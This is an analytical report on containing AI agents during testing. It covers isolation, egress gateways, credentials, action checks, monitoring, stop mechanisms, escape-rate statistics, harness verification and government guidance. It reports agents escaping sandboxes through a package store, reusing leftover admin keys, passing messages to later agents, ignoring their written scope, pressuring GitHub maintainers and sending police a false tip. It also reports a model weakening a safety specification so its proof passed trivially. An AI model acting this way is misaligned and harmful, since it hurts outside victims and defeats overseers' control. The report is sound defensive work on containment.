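None of these requirements can replace the others. For example, a standard could require operators to run a short program inside each sandbox that tries to contact an outside address. This test would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular within minutes. OpenAI's sandboxes might well have passed it, because the way out ran through Artifactory. At AISI, the test would have detected a connection that everyone already knew about.

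Testing the barrier against skilled attackers would address OpenAI's problem, but it is much more expensive than a connection check, and the results go out of date when a more capable model arrives. The effort is also wasted if the agents later use a different network from the one tested.

When access is intentional, the operator has to control how the agent uses it. A gateway could let an agent download tools from GitHub but stop it from opening accounts or posting there. AISI is now building finer network controls like this, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The Philadelphia case is harder, because an agent that tests web forms has to submit some of them. A gateway can't easily distinguish a harmless form from a false witness statement, so the operator may have to restrict the agent to approved sites or have a person approve each submission.

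Adding a written scope takes little effort in every case, although OpenAI's agents disregarded theirs. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at Irregular if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

### How often does this happen?

The disclosed cases do not give a reliable rate for how often agents cross boundaries. About 1 in 12 of AISI's runs went out of scope, while Irregular's figure is below 1 in 10,000. Much of the gap may come from what each organisation counted. Every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude could have obtained access, and Anthropic does not say how many had a working connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among them would be of the same order of magnitude as AISI's.

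The number of known incidents is also a minimum. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, and still missed an incident that was six months old. Google knew about its cases before the public did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, mentions various sandbox misconfigurations that models used without compromising anything outside, but gives no total. Some of these were presumably near misses. A laboratory that has disclosed no incidents may have had none or may not have searched for them.

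However, most of these agents were attempting difficult hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so their behavior is a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Estimating how often agents cross boundaries would require a laboratory to publish how many runs had an open internet connection, how many of those it searched, and how reliably its search finds incidents planted as a check. AISI comes closest, since all 122 of its runs were online and it reviewed every one, but it has not published how many incidents its review would probably miss.

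## How is an agent contained, and how can containment be tested?

Operators have six main controls for containing an agent: isolated machines, a closed network, limited credentials, checks on individual actions, monitoring and a way to stop everything. Each would have prevented some, but not all, of what happened in the summer of 2026. Combining them helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons, but much less if they share a weakness.

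### The six layers

The innermost layer is the machine on which the agent's commands run. A container separates programs that share one operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is usually the stronger barrier. Either can keep an agent away from the operator's files and the program that grades the test, but both depend on underlying software that may have flaws. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the core of the Linux operating system for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it. Careless configuration is a more ordinary danger. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models reliably escape containers that have common misconfigurations, in a test that kept each container inside a virtual machine.

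*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) recommends combining containers with read-only system files, network filtering and limits on memory and processor use. It states that none of the escape attempts known by then had succeeded against "properly hardened environments". This claim is close to circular, since people would probably say that any environment an agent escaped from had not been properly hardened. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes a few weeks after publication.

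Isolation does nothing about a connection that the operator has provided. AISI's agents pressured strangers on GitHub without ever leaving their virtual machines.

Under a default-deny egress policy, a gateway blocks every outgoing connection except those on an allowlist. This stops an agent from attacking outsiders or sending data out. If the gateway runs on separate equipment, it can keep working even after the agent has taken over the machine it runs on. The allowlist is the weak point, because an allowed service may have connections of its own. At OpenAI, the package store gave agents a way onto the internet like this. An operator therefore has to check what each allowed service can reach, and what those destinations can reach in turn.

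Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give an agent access to other systems. A narrow credential works for one service and one kind of action, and a short-lived one expires, perhaps after an hour. Both limits reduce the damage if an agent misuses or leaks a credential. If each agent has its own credentials, the operator can also see which agent did what, and cut one off without stopping the others.

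However, the operator controls only the credentials it issues. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the summer's cases the models got into real systems by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Those credentials belonged to the victims, so a laboratory couldn't set them to expire.

The next layer checks individual actions before the harness or gateway carries them out. When a vendor's agent tests an online retailer, for example, the harness can let it scan the shop's server, refuse any request addressed to the payment company, and hold a database deletion until a person approves it. The check has to run somewhere the agent can't edit. Ordinary code then applies the rule, so the rule holds even if an attacker has tricked the model or the model's own reasoning has led it to ignore its instructions.

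Such checks work best on simple actions. If the agent may type any command into a terminal, the harness can check only a line of text whose effects are hard to predict. A permitted action can also do harm through its content, as with the form Claude filled in on the Philadelphia police site.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other layers fail to stop, and it prevents harm only if someone acts on the alert in time. OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, meaning it monitors everything an agent does in a run, including its chain of thought. Moon and Varshney cite research showing that a chain of thought doesn't always match what drives a model's answer, so a monitor also needs a record of the agent's actions, kept where the agent can't alter it.

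There is some evidence that AI agents are improving more slowly at evading detection than at attacking. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Monitoring may therefore remain useful longer than some other defences, although an agent that evades detection half the time is still a serious problem.

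The last layer is a stop mechanism. It has to work when everything else has failed, so it can't depend on anything the agent may have broken or overloaded. Singh and colleagues give an example from robotics, where a stop command offers no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. For a security agent, the equivalent mistake would be sending the stop command over a network that the agent controls. Cutting the machine's power or its network link from outside is more dependable.

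Singh and colleagues also want testers to verify that a restart can't silently restore the authority that the stop removed. In July, for example, some of OpenAI's agents used keys left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent also can't recall data it has already sent, or end a program it has started on someone else's computer.

### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose a laboratory's virtual machine and its gateway each fail to contain an agent in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 run out of 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

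Real barriers often have something in common, such as an administrator password or an engineer who misunderstood the design. Reliability engineers have a standard way of allowing for this, called the beta-factor model. It splits each barrier's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a shared cause that disables every barrier at once. If Q is the chance that one barrier fails and β is the share of failures with a shared cause, two barriers fail together with probability

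βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is about 11 times the figure for independent barriers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Barriers, each failing in 1 run out of 100 | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

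A third barrier with the same shared weakness adds almost no protection. Reducing shared causes from 10% of failures to 1% helps much more, because two barriers then fail together in only about 1 run in 5,000.

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the model probably makes containment look more reliable than it is. The model was designed for equipment that fails at random, such as pumps and valves, whereas an agent searches for a weakness shared by every safeguard. Once an agent finds one, it can use that weakness every time and tell other agents about it.

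An assessor should therefore check what the layers have in common before counting them as separate barriers. If one administrator account controls both a gateway and a virtual machine, they are closer to one barrier than two. Likewise, a monitor that relies on logs the agent can edit is not a fully separate barrier. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a robot's safety guard loses its independence if it uses the same easily fooled sensors as the system it guards.

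### How many clean runs are enough?

In AISI's incident, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 4.5% to 14.4% (by the Wilson method, which suits small counts). Even with ten failures, the upper bound is about three times the lower bound.

A test with no escapes can only put an upper bound on the escape rate. If each run has a chance p of ending in an escape, the chance that none of n runs does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. A hundred runs without an escape therefore rule out only escape rates above about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that agents escape in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 runs without an escape.

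Even that rate may be too high for a large laboratory. Anthropic's search in July covered 141,006 test runs, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 14 escapes in that many runs.

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failure, which was clearly untrue at AISI. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79 (1.3%). The rate for Mythos 5 is well above the pooled interval. If a requirement set one limit for all models together, a laboratory could meet it by adding runs of a weak model.

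The calculations also assume that one run doesn't affect another. At AISI, later agents found instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left for them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a similar case, in which one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made. If 30,000 agents work in groups of 100 and share everything they learn within each group, the test amounts to 300 independent trials, and a clean result shows only that fewer than about 1 group in 100 breaks out.

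A model update also breaks the assumptions. The old model's clean runs are evidence about the new model only if the two behave alike, and developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

Many clean runs also contain no attempt to escape, so they provide little evidence of how strong the barrier is. An agent that solves its task in the intended way may never test the barrier. OpenAI's agents mostly turned to their message board when working on tasks that none of its models had ever solved. A containment test should therefore include tasks with no legitimate solution, and report both how often agents attacked the barrier and how often they got through.

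Looking for weaknesses directly is usually more efficient. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SandboxEval, a tool that checks a test harness for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration errors. It found and fixed several, including a previously unnoticed one that let attackers impersonate other users.

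Finding one such flaw can be more useful than thousands of clean runs, because the operator can fix it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret unless someone has planted a few flaws beforehand to see how many the search catches.

### Proving that a harness obeys its rules

An operator's runs, however many, are only a sample of what agents might do. Moon and Varshney suggest proving a property of the harness instead, a method they call containment verification.

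A proof of containment requires a harness that accepts only a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof treats the model as a black box that may return any action on the list, in any order. It must show that the harness never produces an effect that breaks the policy. Since the proof makes no assumptions about the model's training, ability or intentions, a more capable model can't invalidate it.

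Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified description of the harness obeys the policy at every step, whatever action arrives. They then prove that each step of a more detailed description matches some step of the simplified one. Because the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after every step, so no sequence of actions can make the detailed version break the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies the argument and then converts the code into a Python program that can run the agent.

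The demonstration used PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, with four action types. Under the policy, an agent could read files only inside its workspace, call only allowlisted tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. As far as Moon and Varshney know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework before.

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the modelled interface. It does not cover flaws in Python, the operating system or the hardware, or any network connection the agent can use without going through the harness. A proof of this kind might have shown that OpenAI's agents could send only permitted requests to the package store, but it would not have covered what the package store did with those requests. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend using a sandbox as well.

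The policy can also be wrong. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in the demonstration. A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but someone still has to judge whether the proven statement is the right one. In one experiment, Claude could see the program's code while writing the safety property, and it left empty a field that the property depended on. The property was then trivially true, much as "every file the agent opened was permitted" is true if nobody records which files it opened. The proof passed Dafny and three extra checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch bad specifications.

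A further difficulty with security agents is that penetration testing, whether by humans or AI, usually calls for a general command line. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a harness offers one, the guarantee is only as good as the command line. A vendor could instead offer narrower actions, such as "scan this address", and have the harness check each address against the authorised scope, but the agent would be much less free to improvise. The method seems better suited to a defensive agent with a short list of duties, such as disconnecting an infected machine or installing an approved patch.

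### Grading the evidence

An assessor may have a proof about the harness, results from a few thousand test runs and an inspection of the gateway, and needs a way to judge what they show together. Singh and colleagues propose grading the evidence as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear on each of fifteen dimensions. These include containment, observability (whether the logs capture what matters), reproducibility and the realism of the simulated attacks.

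The grades apply to a specific claim. The assessor lists the dimensions without which the claim would collapse, and the claim then gets the lowest grade among them. In symbols, for a claim D with necessary dimensions Rel(D) and a grade e(d) on each one,

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D)

An unclear grade counts as absent. For containment, a strong grade requires a boundary and a means of intervening that someone has tested. Thorough documentation without complete testing earns a moderate grade at best.

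In one of their worked examples, an agent performs well on simulated websites, and a buyer might conclude that it is safe to give the agent real accounts. The evidence is strong on observability and reproducibility, but there is none on whether anything would contain the agent once it had real accounts, so the buyer's claim is rated "absent". The test supports only the narrower claim that the agent can complete such tasks with the authority it had in the simulation.

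The rule would have been useful at Irregular, where the AI companies believed the test environment was offline but apparently none had verified it. Their evidence of containment was unclear at best, so it would have counted as absent, however good the rest of the test was.

The framework has limits, which Singh and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The grades are judgements, and so is the choice of which dimensions a claim depends on. The final grade is not a probability, and strong grades throughout don't prove that a system is safe. The rule also applies to evidence and shouldn't be applied to the barriers, because a claim fails if any necessary support is missing, while an agent stays contained if any one barrier holds.

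### What containment has to withstand

The best recent measure of the hacking ability a barrier must withstand comes from a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in for models to find. It also had stronger defences, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

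Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Working without help, they had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, starting from a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

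Successful runs took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection, but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in a simulated network, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.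 However, AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

Zero Energy measures breaking in, which is similar to breaking out of containment because a contained agent has to attack the services around it to escape. A laboratory has some advantage over a company because its test network can be much simpler, with no need for email, employees or old software. But relying on careful design is risky, because the misconfigured router was in a network that specialists had built and reviewed with security as the main purpose.

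The most important caveat to this result is that there were no defenders. The result suggests that a well-hardened network can't contain agents like these if nobody is watching it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had responded to alerts. The run times give a rough idea of how fast defenders would have to respond. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its agents, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

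The results also show how quickly a containment test can go out of date. A network that withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed a test based on that model, then failed against its successor. In September, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's result doesn't strictly contradict this, because Zero Energy lacked some protections and the two organisations tested different systems. But a certifier that had relied on Irregular's finding would have had to reconsider it within about three months.

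Cost is a further constraint. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 30,000 runs of this difficulty would cost about $5 million and take about 53 years of running time, so the operator would have to run many at once. OpenAI could afford that, even for every new model, but a small vendor or an independent test laboratory probably could not.

### What a testable requirement has to state

An assessor can test a containment requirement only if it specifies the boundary, the adversary, the evidence that counts and the date or event on which the result expires. A requirement such as "Agents must be securely contained" specifies none of these.

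A containment claim has to specify what may cross the boundary and what the claim doesn't cover. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, is a good example. It claims only that the container keeps the agent away from the benchmark's answers and other hidden files. It states that the network is not isolated, because the agent needs a connection to reach its model, and that the only restriction on other network calls is an instruction in the prompt. If the file isolation is unavailable, the system records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. An assessor could check each of these statements.

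A description of the adversary includes the model, the harness and whether the usual safeguards are on. It also includes the number of agents, whether they can communicate, how long they have and what access they start with. Without these details, "no agent escaped" could be the result of testing one weak model for ten minutes.

The evidence should include the number of independent trials, what counted as a failure, and how often agents attacked the barrier. The records need to come from a system the agents couldn't alter.

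A containment test result should expire when the model, the harness or the barrier changes, or when someone discloses a serious flaw in the underlying software. A fixed expiry date is a useful backup, but in 2026 an annual certificate would have stayed valid through several generations of models.

Such a requirement for a laboratory's gateway might read as follows. The gateway must block all traffic from the test network except requests to one named package store, which must have no internet connection of its own. Before the laboratory tests a new model, 30 separate groups of agents must each spend 48 hours trying to solve a set of tasks, some of them impossible. The agents must run the new model with reduced safeguards and be able to communicate within their group. An outside tester must find no forbidden traffic in the gateway's records. The result lapses when the model, harness or gateway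 changes. If none of the 30 groups got through, that would show only that fewer than about one group in ten does, so the laboratory would need separate evidence that its monitoring and stop mechanism work.

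## What does government guidance ask for?

By December 2026, governments had backed at least four sets of guidance on containing AI agents. In May, six agencies from five countries advised organisations on deploying agents. On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for training and testing. On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on test environments. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has also published a containment playbook.

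All four are voluntary and recommend broadly similar things. An operator that followed them carefully would probably have avoided most of the summer's incidents. It would find it harder to prove to others that it had followed them, because much of the advice depends on the operator's own judgment of what is necessary or possible.

### What the American agencies count as an incident

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA wrote the American document. Johnson describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies note that its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

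Their definition of a control incident covers uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits. The word "implicit" matters because several of the limits that agents crossed in the summer were unwritten. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and Anthropic's instructions for its web tasks did not forbid submitting forms. Both cases arguably still qualify, since any reasonable operator would expect an agent not to bully a software maintainer or invent a witness statement.

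The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. Irregular's cases would therefore count, even if Irregular is right that they were not "sandbox escapes". An incident also doesn't have to affect an outsider. Google reportedly said nothing about Gemini's three intrusions because it saw no damage, but this definition would not exclude them for that reason.

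On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the Artifactory package store. If OpenAI had recorded the attempt as a near miss and investigated it, staff might have closed that route two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The definition is weak because it requires an agent's actions to be "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. They leave discussion of severity scores to future work. In the meantime, a laboratory can rate its own incident as minor and conclude that few of the practices apply.

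### The ten practices

The practices follow the usual stages of managing a security incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour<br>4. Check that the monitoring works and protect it |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and stop the agents |
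| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before a restart |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Inform the public |

The agencies link most of the detailed advice to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security goals that many companies already use, so a security team can add the practices to its existing programme. The links also show that much of the advice is ordinary good security. Of the ten technical controls under practice 1, nine refer to earlier guidance. The other advises operators to give agents instructions that state the task's scope and restrictions, whereas conventional security rarely involves instructing a program to avoid something it can access.

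### Technical controls

Two of the controls limit an agent's reach. The operator should give the agent only the access its task requires, and should send any network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway, with an allowlist where possible. The limit on access would have ruled out the shared credential that let OpenAI's agents write files to Artifactory, which they needed only for downloading packages. The allowlist would have helped less, because Artifactory would have been on it. OpenAI would have had to follow another control, mapping unauthorised communication across internal and external systems, to find the way out through Artifactory.

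The same control covers "persistence mechanisms", meaning anything an agent can leave behind for later use, such as a file, an account or a key. The agencies are especially concerned about ways to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to run a model where nobody is monitoring it. An agent that did either could keep running after its operator shut down the original, even if the stop mechanism was well designed.

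The agencies also recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels and using single-use infrastructure, which an operator builds for one run and then destroys. Both measures would have hindered OpenAI's agents, which passed messages and administrator keys to later agents through a package store that remained after their own runs ended. But a package store is useful largely because many sandboxes share it and it stays in place. The agencies recommend these measures, like the allowlist, only "where possible", so an operator can decide that the shared store is worth the risk.

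To prepare for trouble, operators should write a control policy that sets out what happens in defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. If OpenAI's policy had stated that scanning inside the research network ends the run, software could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June. Instead, the decision was left to on-call staff, who advised that there was no need. But a false alarm could end an expensive run, so operators will be tempted to define the scenarios narrowly.

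They should also be able to block or terminate an agent "rapidly". OpenAI's response on 19 July was clearly too slow, but the agencies set no time limit that an assessor could judge it against.

Under the most demanding control, operators should design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. That expectation looks realistic after Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models beat in every completed run. An operator that accepts it can't call a breach unforeseeable when an agent finds a forgotten setting.

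The guidance says operators should have both people and AI systems attack controls before putting them into use, which is called red-teaming. It says they should use AI systems for this only where an attack that strays out of scope could not harm critical systems. AISI's search for flaws in a staging copy of its own platform seems to fit this advice well. But a power company can't always make a faithful copy of its network, and the barriers around critical systems most need testing against a capable agent. The agencies also leave red-teaming for critical systems to future work.

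Another problem is that the agencies advise organisations to test controls before deploying them but do not explicitly ask them to repeat the tests when a stronger model arrives. A laboratory could have tested its gateway against GPT-5.6 Sol, kept it for GPT-6 Astra and still followed the control as written. The agencies do want organisations to consult the practices continuously, but this is much vaguer than a rule that test results expire when the model changes.

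An outside assessor could check some of the ten controls in a day, such as whether the control policy exists and whether all traffic passes through the gateway. The assessor and the laboratory would argue over the meaning of others, such as the last, which calls for "good engineering practices".

### Auditors, monitors and executives

Under practice 2, organisations should run drills and work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson says these outsiders would assess the controls and monitoring around agent tests.

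Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily for audits on a few little-known nonprofits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security or incident-response firms. The complaint is partly justified, because METR's investigation of the July attack covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards, which a security firm would normally want to inspect. However, skill in securing networks doesn't necessarily help anyone interpret a thousand long transcripts of agents reasoning about how to deceive a grader. A thorough audit probably needs both kinds of expertise.

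The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the agents under test. However, Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this, because there is too much data for people to read.

There is evidence for both positions. No human team could have read the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. But Anthropic's first AI-led search missed a real intrusion, and the model METR used to search transcripts also made mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to have AI systems sort the material, have people check both the alerts and a sample of the rest, and use simple rules at the gateway that don't depend on human or AI judgement. This is close to the mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI that experts recommended to Johnson's publication,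 CyberScoop.

The guidance also calls for companies to adopt shutdown policies, and for senior executives who know the risks to be personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI in early July, involving executives would have achieved little unless someone had also told them about the agents' message board.

### Reporting and the victims

The last three practices ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Incidents over the summer gave the agencies good reason to include all three. The Philadelphia police learned about Claude's false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic's two contactable victims at Irregular had not noticed the intrusions. Johnson adds that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Unless companies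 report them, outsiders can't tell whether that estimate is reasonable or far too high.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the document for leaving victims dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps businesses detect and investigate intrusions, and so has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more help, but the criticism still deserves an answer on its merits.

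The agencies did consider victims. Practice 8 is about affected parties and comes before the practice on notifying government. Under practice 2, organisations should create channels for outsiders to report control incidents and share information. The preventive controls also protect potential victims, probably more than any notification can.

However, an inbound channel only helps a victim that knows which laboratory to contact. Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion into its systems without learning from OpenAI who was behind it. A company in that position depends on the laboratory to notice its agents' attack, identify the victim and contact it. The practices encourage laboratories to do this, but they don't give victims a right to be told.

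The document also does little to help a victim respond during an attack, since it is written for the organisations running the agents. For the victim, an AI agent in its network is a cybersecurity incident, so NIST's general advice on incident response applies. NIST plans to update that advice and to clarify how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility and coordinate, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin about a meeting in May.

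The cases at Irregular show why that is needed. Irregular ran the environment, Anthropic supplied the model, and both contributed to the mistake. A victim would want to know which company had to contact them. Parnes's criticism is therefore fair about what victims can rely on, but less fair about what the agencies recommend.

### Australia's guidance for testers

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* is narrower. It is for organisations that test AI models and agents to measure their hacking ability or to prepare them for use in cyber defence. It concentrates on risky tests, in which an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or in which the tester has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. It does not cover securing production environments, the live systems an organisation depends on.

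The primary readers are senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information officers and chief information security officers. This is sensible because someone has to decide whether a test is worth its risk before engineers start configuring a gateway. The audience also includes banks or government departments that want to try out a defensive agent, few of which would consider themselves "frontier" developers.

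ASD lists four key actions. Organisations should:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, an exercise known as threat modelling
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly
- test their emergency shutdown procedures, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test
- fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents and evaluations

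Threat modelling would have suited the summer's cases because it starts from what an agent could do with its access, rather than what the operator intended the access for. In OpenAI's test, the operator would have asked what an agent could do with permission to write to the package store. One fairly obvious answer is that it could leave messages for other agents. Few people would have guessed that the agents would go on to attack Hugging Face to find out how a grader worked, but the operator didn't need to predict that motive to stop agents from passing messages through the store.

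ASD also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's agents, for example, disregarded their written scope. The warning is almost self-evident to a tester who has deliberately switched off the safeguards. It is more useful to an organisation trying out a commercial model with its usual protections on, which might easily assume they are enough. OpenAI's experiments with the public ChatGPT harness and prompt suggest that such protections help but are not sufficient on their own.

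Differences in vocabulary make the Australian and American texts harder to compare. ASD uses "AI testing harness" for all the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that surround a test. This is close to what most of the field would call containment, and far broader than the software loop that connects a model to its tools. A certificate for a "harness" could therefore cover very different things depending on which definition the certifier used.

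### Canada's adaptable playbook

Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, developed the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, according to the university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. The guidance is a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk.

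This framing covers harms that a focus on sandboxes can miss. Claude's false tip to the police and the harassment of AISI's maintainer both went beyond the intended task, and neither agent had to break through a barrier to cause harm.

Letting each organisation adapt the advice also makes sense if readers range from a small firm with a scheduling assistant to a laboratory testing a new model's hacking ability. But that flexibility makes the playbook a poor basis for certification on its own. Two organisations could run the same agent, follow the same playbook and set different boundaries because one tolerates more risk. A certifier would have to assess the level of risk each organisation chose as well as its controls, and outsiders the agent might harm have no say in that choice.

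### The allied advice on deployment

The May guidance covers agents in practical use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian edition, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with ASD's cyber security centre, CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. It is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents based on language models.

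The agencies' main recommendations are that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These include both attacks on an agent and the agent's own misbehaviour, a wider scope than that of the October document, which concentrates on actions that nobody instructed. The narrower focus is defensible for a laboratory studying what its models do unprompted, but a company using agents will want to prevent both kinds of failure.

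Taken literally, the advice would rule out most defensive security agents. An agent that can disconnect infected machines or change passwords has powerful access to critical systems, and its task is not low-risk. Yet in November ASD, one of the agencies behind this advice, published guidance on testing agents for use in cyber defence. The two are compatible while the agent is being tested. Once it passes and moves into a working network, the testing guidance no longer covers its environment. The advice still does, and would apparently bar the agent from the work it was tested for.

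### Where the four agree

| Guidance | Setting | Main readers | Typical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Training and evaluation, possibly deployment | Organisations with highly capable agents on long tasks | Send required network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| *Securing AI testing environments* | Cyber testing, excluding production | Senior leaders who authorise tests | Use short-lived credentials that can be revoked |
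| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Agents that could do harm beyond their tasks | Organisations in general | Adapt the playbook to the level of risk |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and partners | Design, deployment and operation | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

The clearest point the American, Australian and allied documents have in common is that an agent's access should be limited. They also treat the operator as responsible for containing the agent, however well the model usually behaves. This in effect rejects Anthropic's original position in July, when it built no barrier of its own and relied on a supplier's environment it had not checked.

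The agencies differ more on testing. The American agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls, while ASD's key actions emphasise threat modelling and testing the shutdown procedure. The allied agencies recommend careful assessment and ongoing assurance in more general terms. Doing all of this could be useful, but different operators' results would be hard to compare because the recommendations don't specify a common set of tasks or a minimum number of runs.

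The American technical controls, ASD's key actions and the allied agencies' main recommendations contain no numbers. Operators have to decide for themselves how often an agent may escape, how quickly they must be able to stop one and how long a "short-lived" credential may last. The American agencies have a reasonable defence, since they expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the practices. A figure chosen in October might have been outdated by December. Companies also don't publish how often their agents cross boundaries, so there is little evidence on which to base an acceptable rate.

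This guidance doesn't suit commercial penetration testing well. A vendor's agent attacks a customer's live systems with permission, so ASD's exclusion of production environments leaves much of the danger uncovered. The American practices are mainly for laboratories, and the allied agencies would prefer that nobody gave an agent such a sensitive task. A retailer deciding whether an agent can safely test its web shop needs more specific rules about targets, permissions and when to stop.

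## What does the OWASP standard for autonomous penetration testing require?

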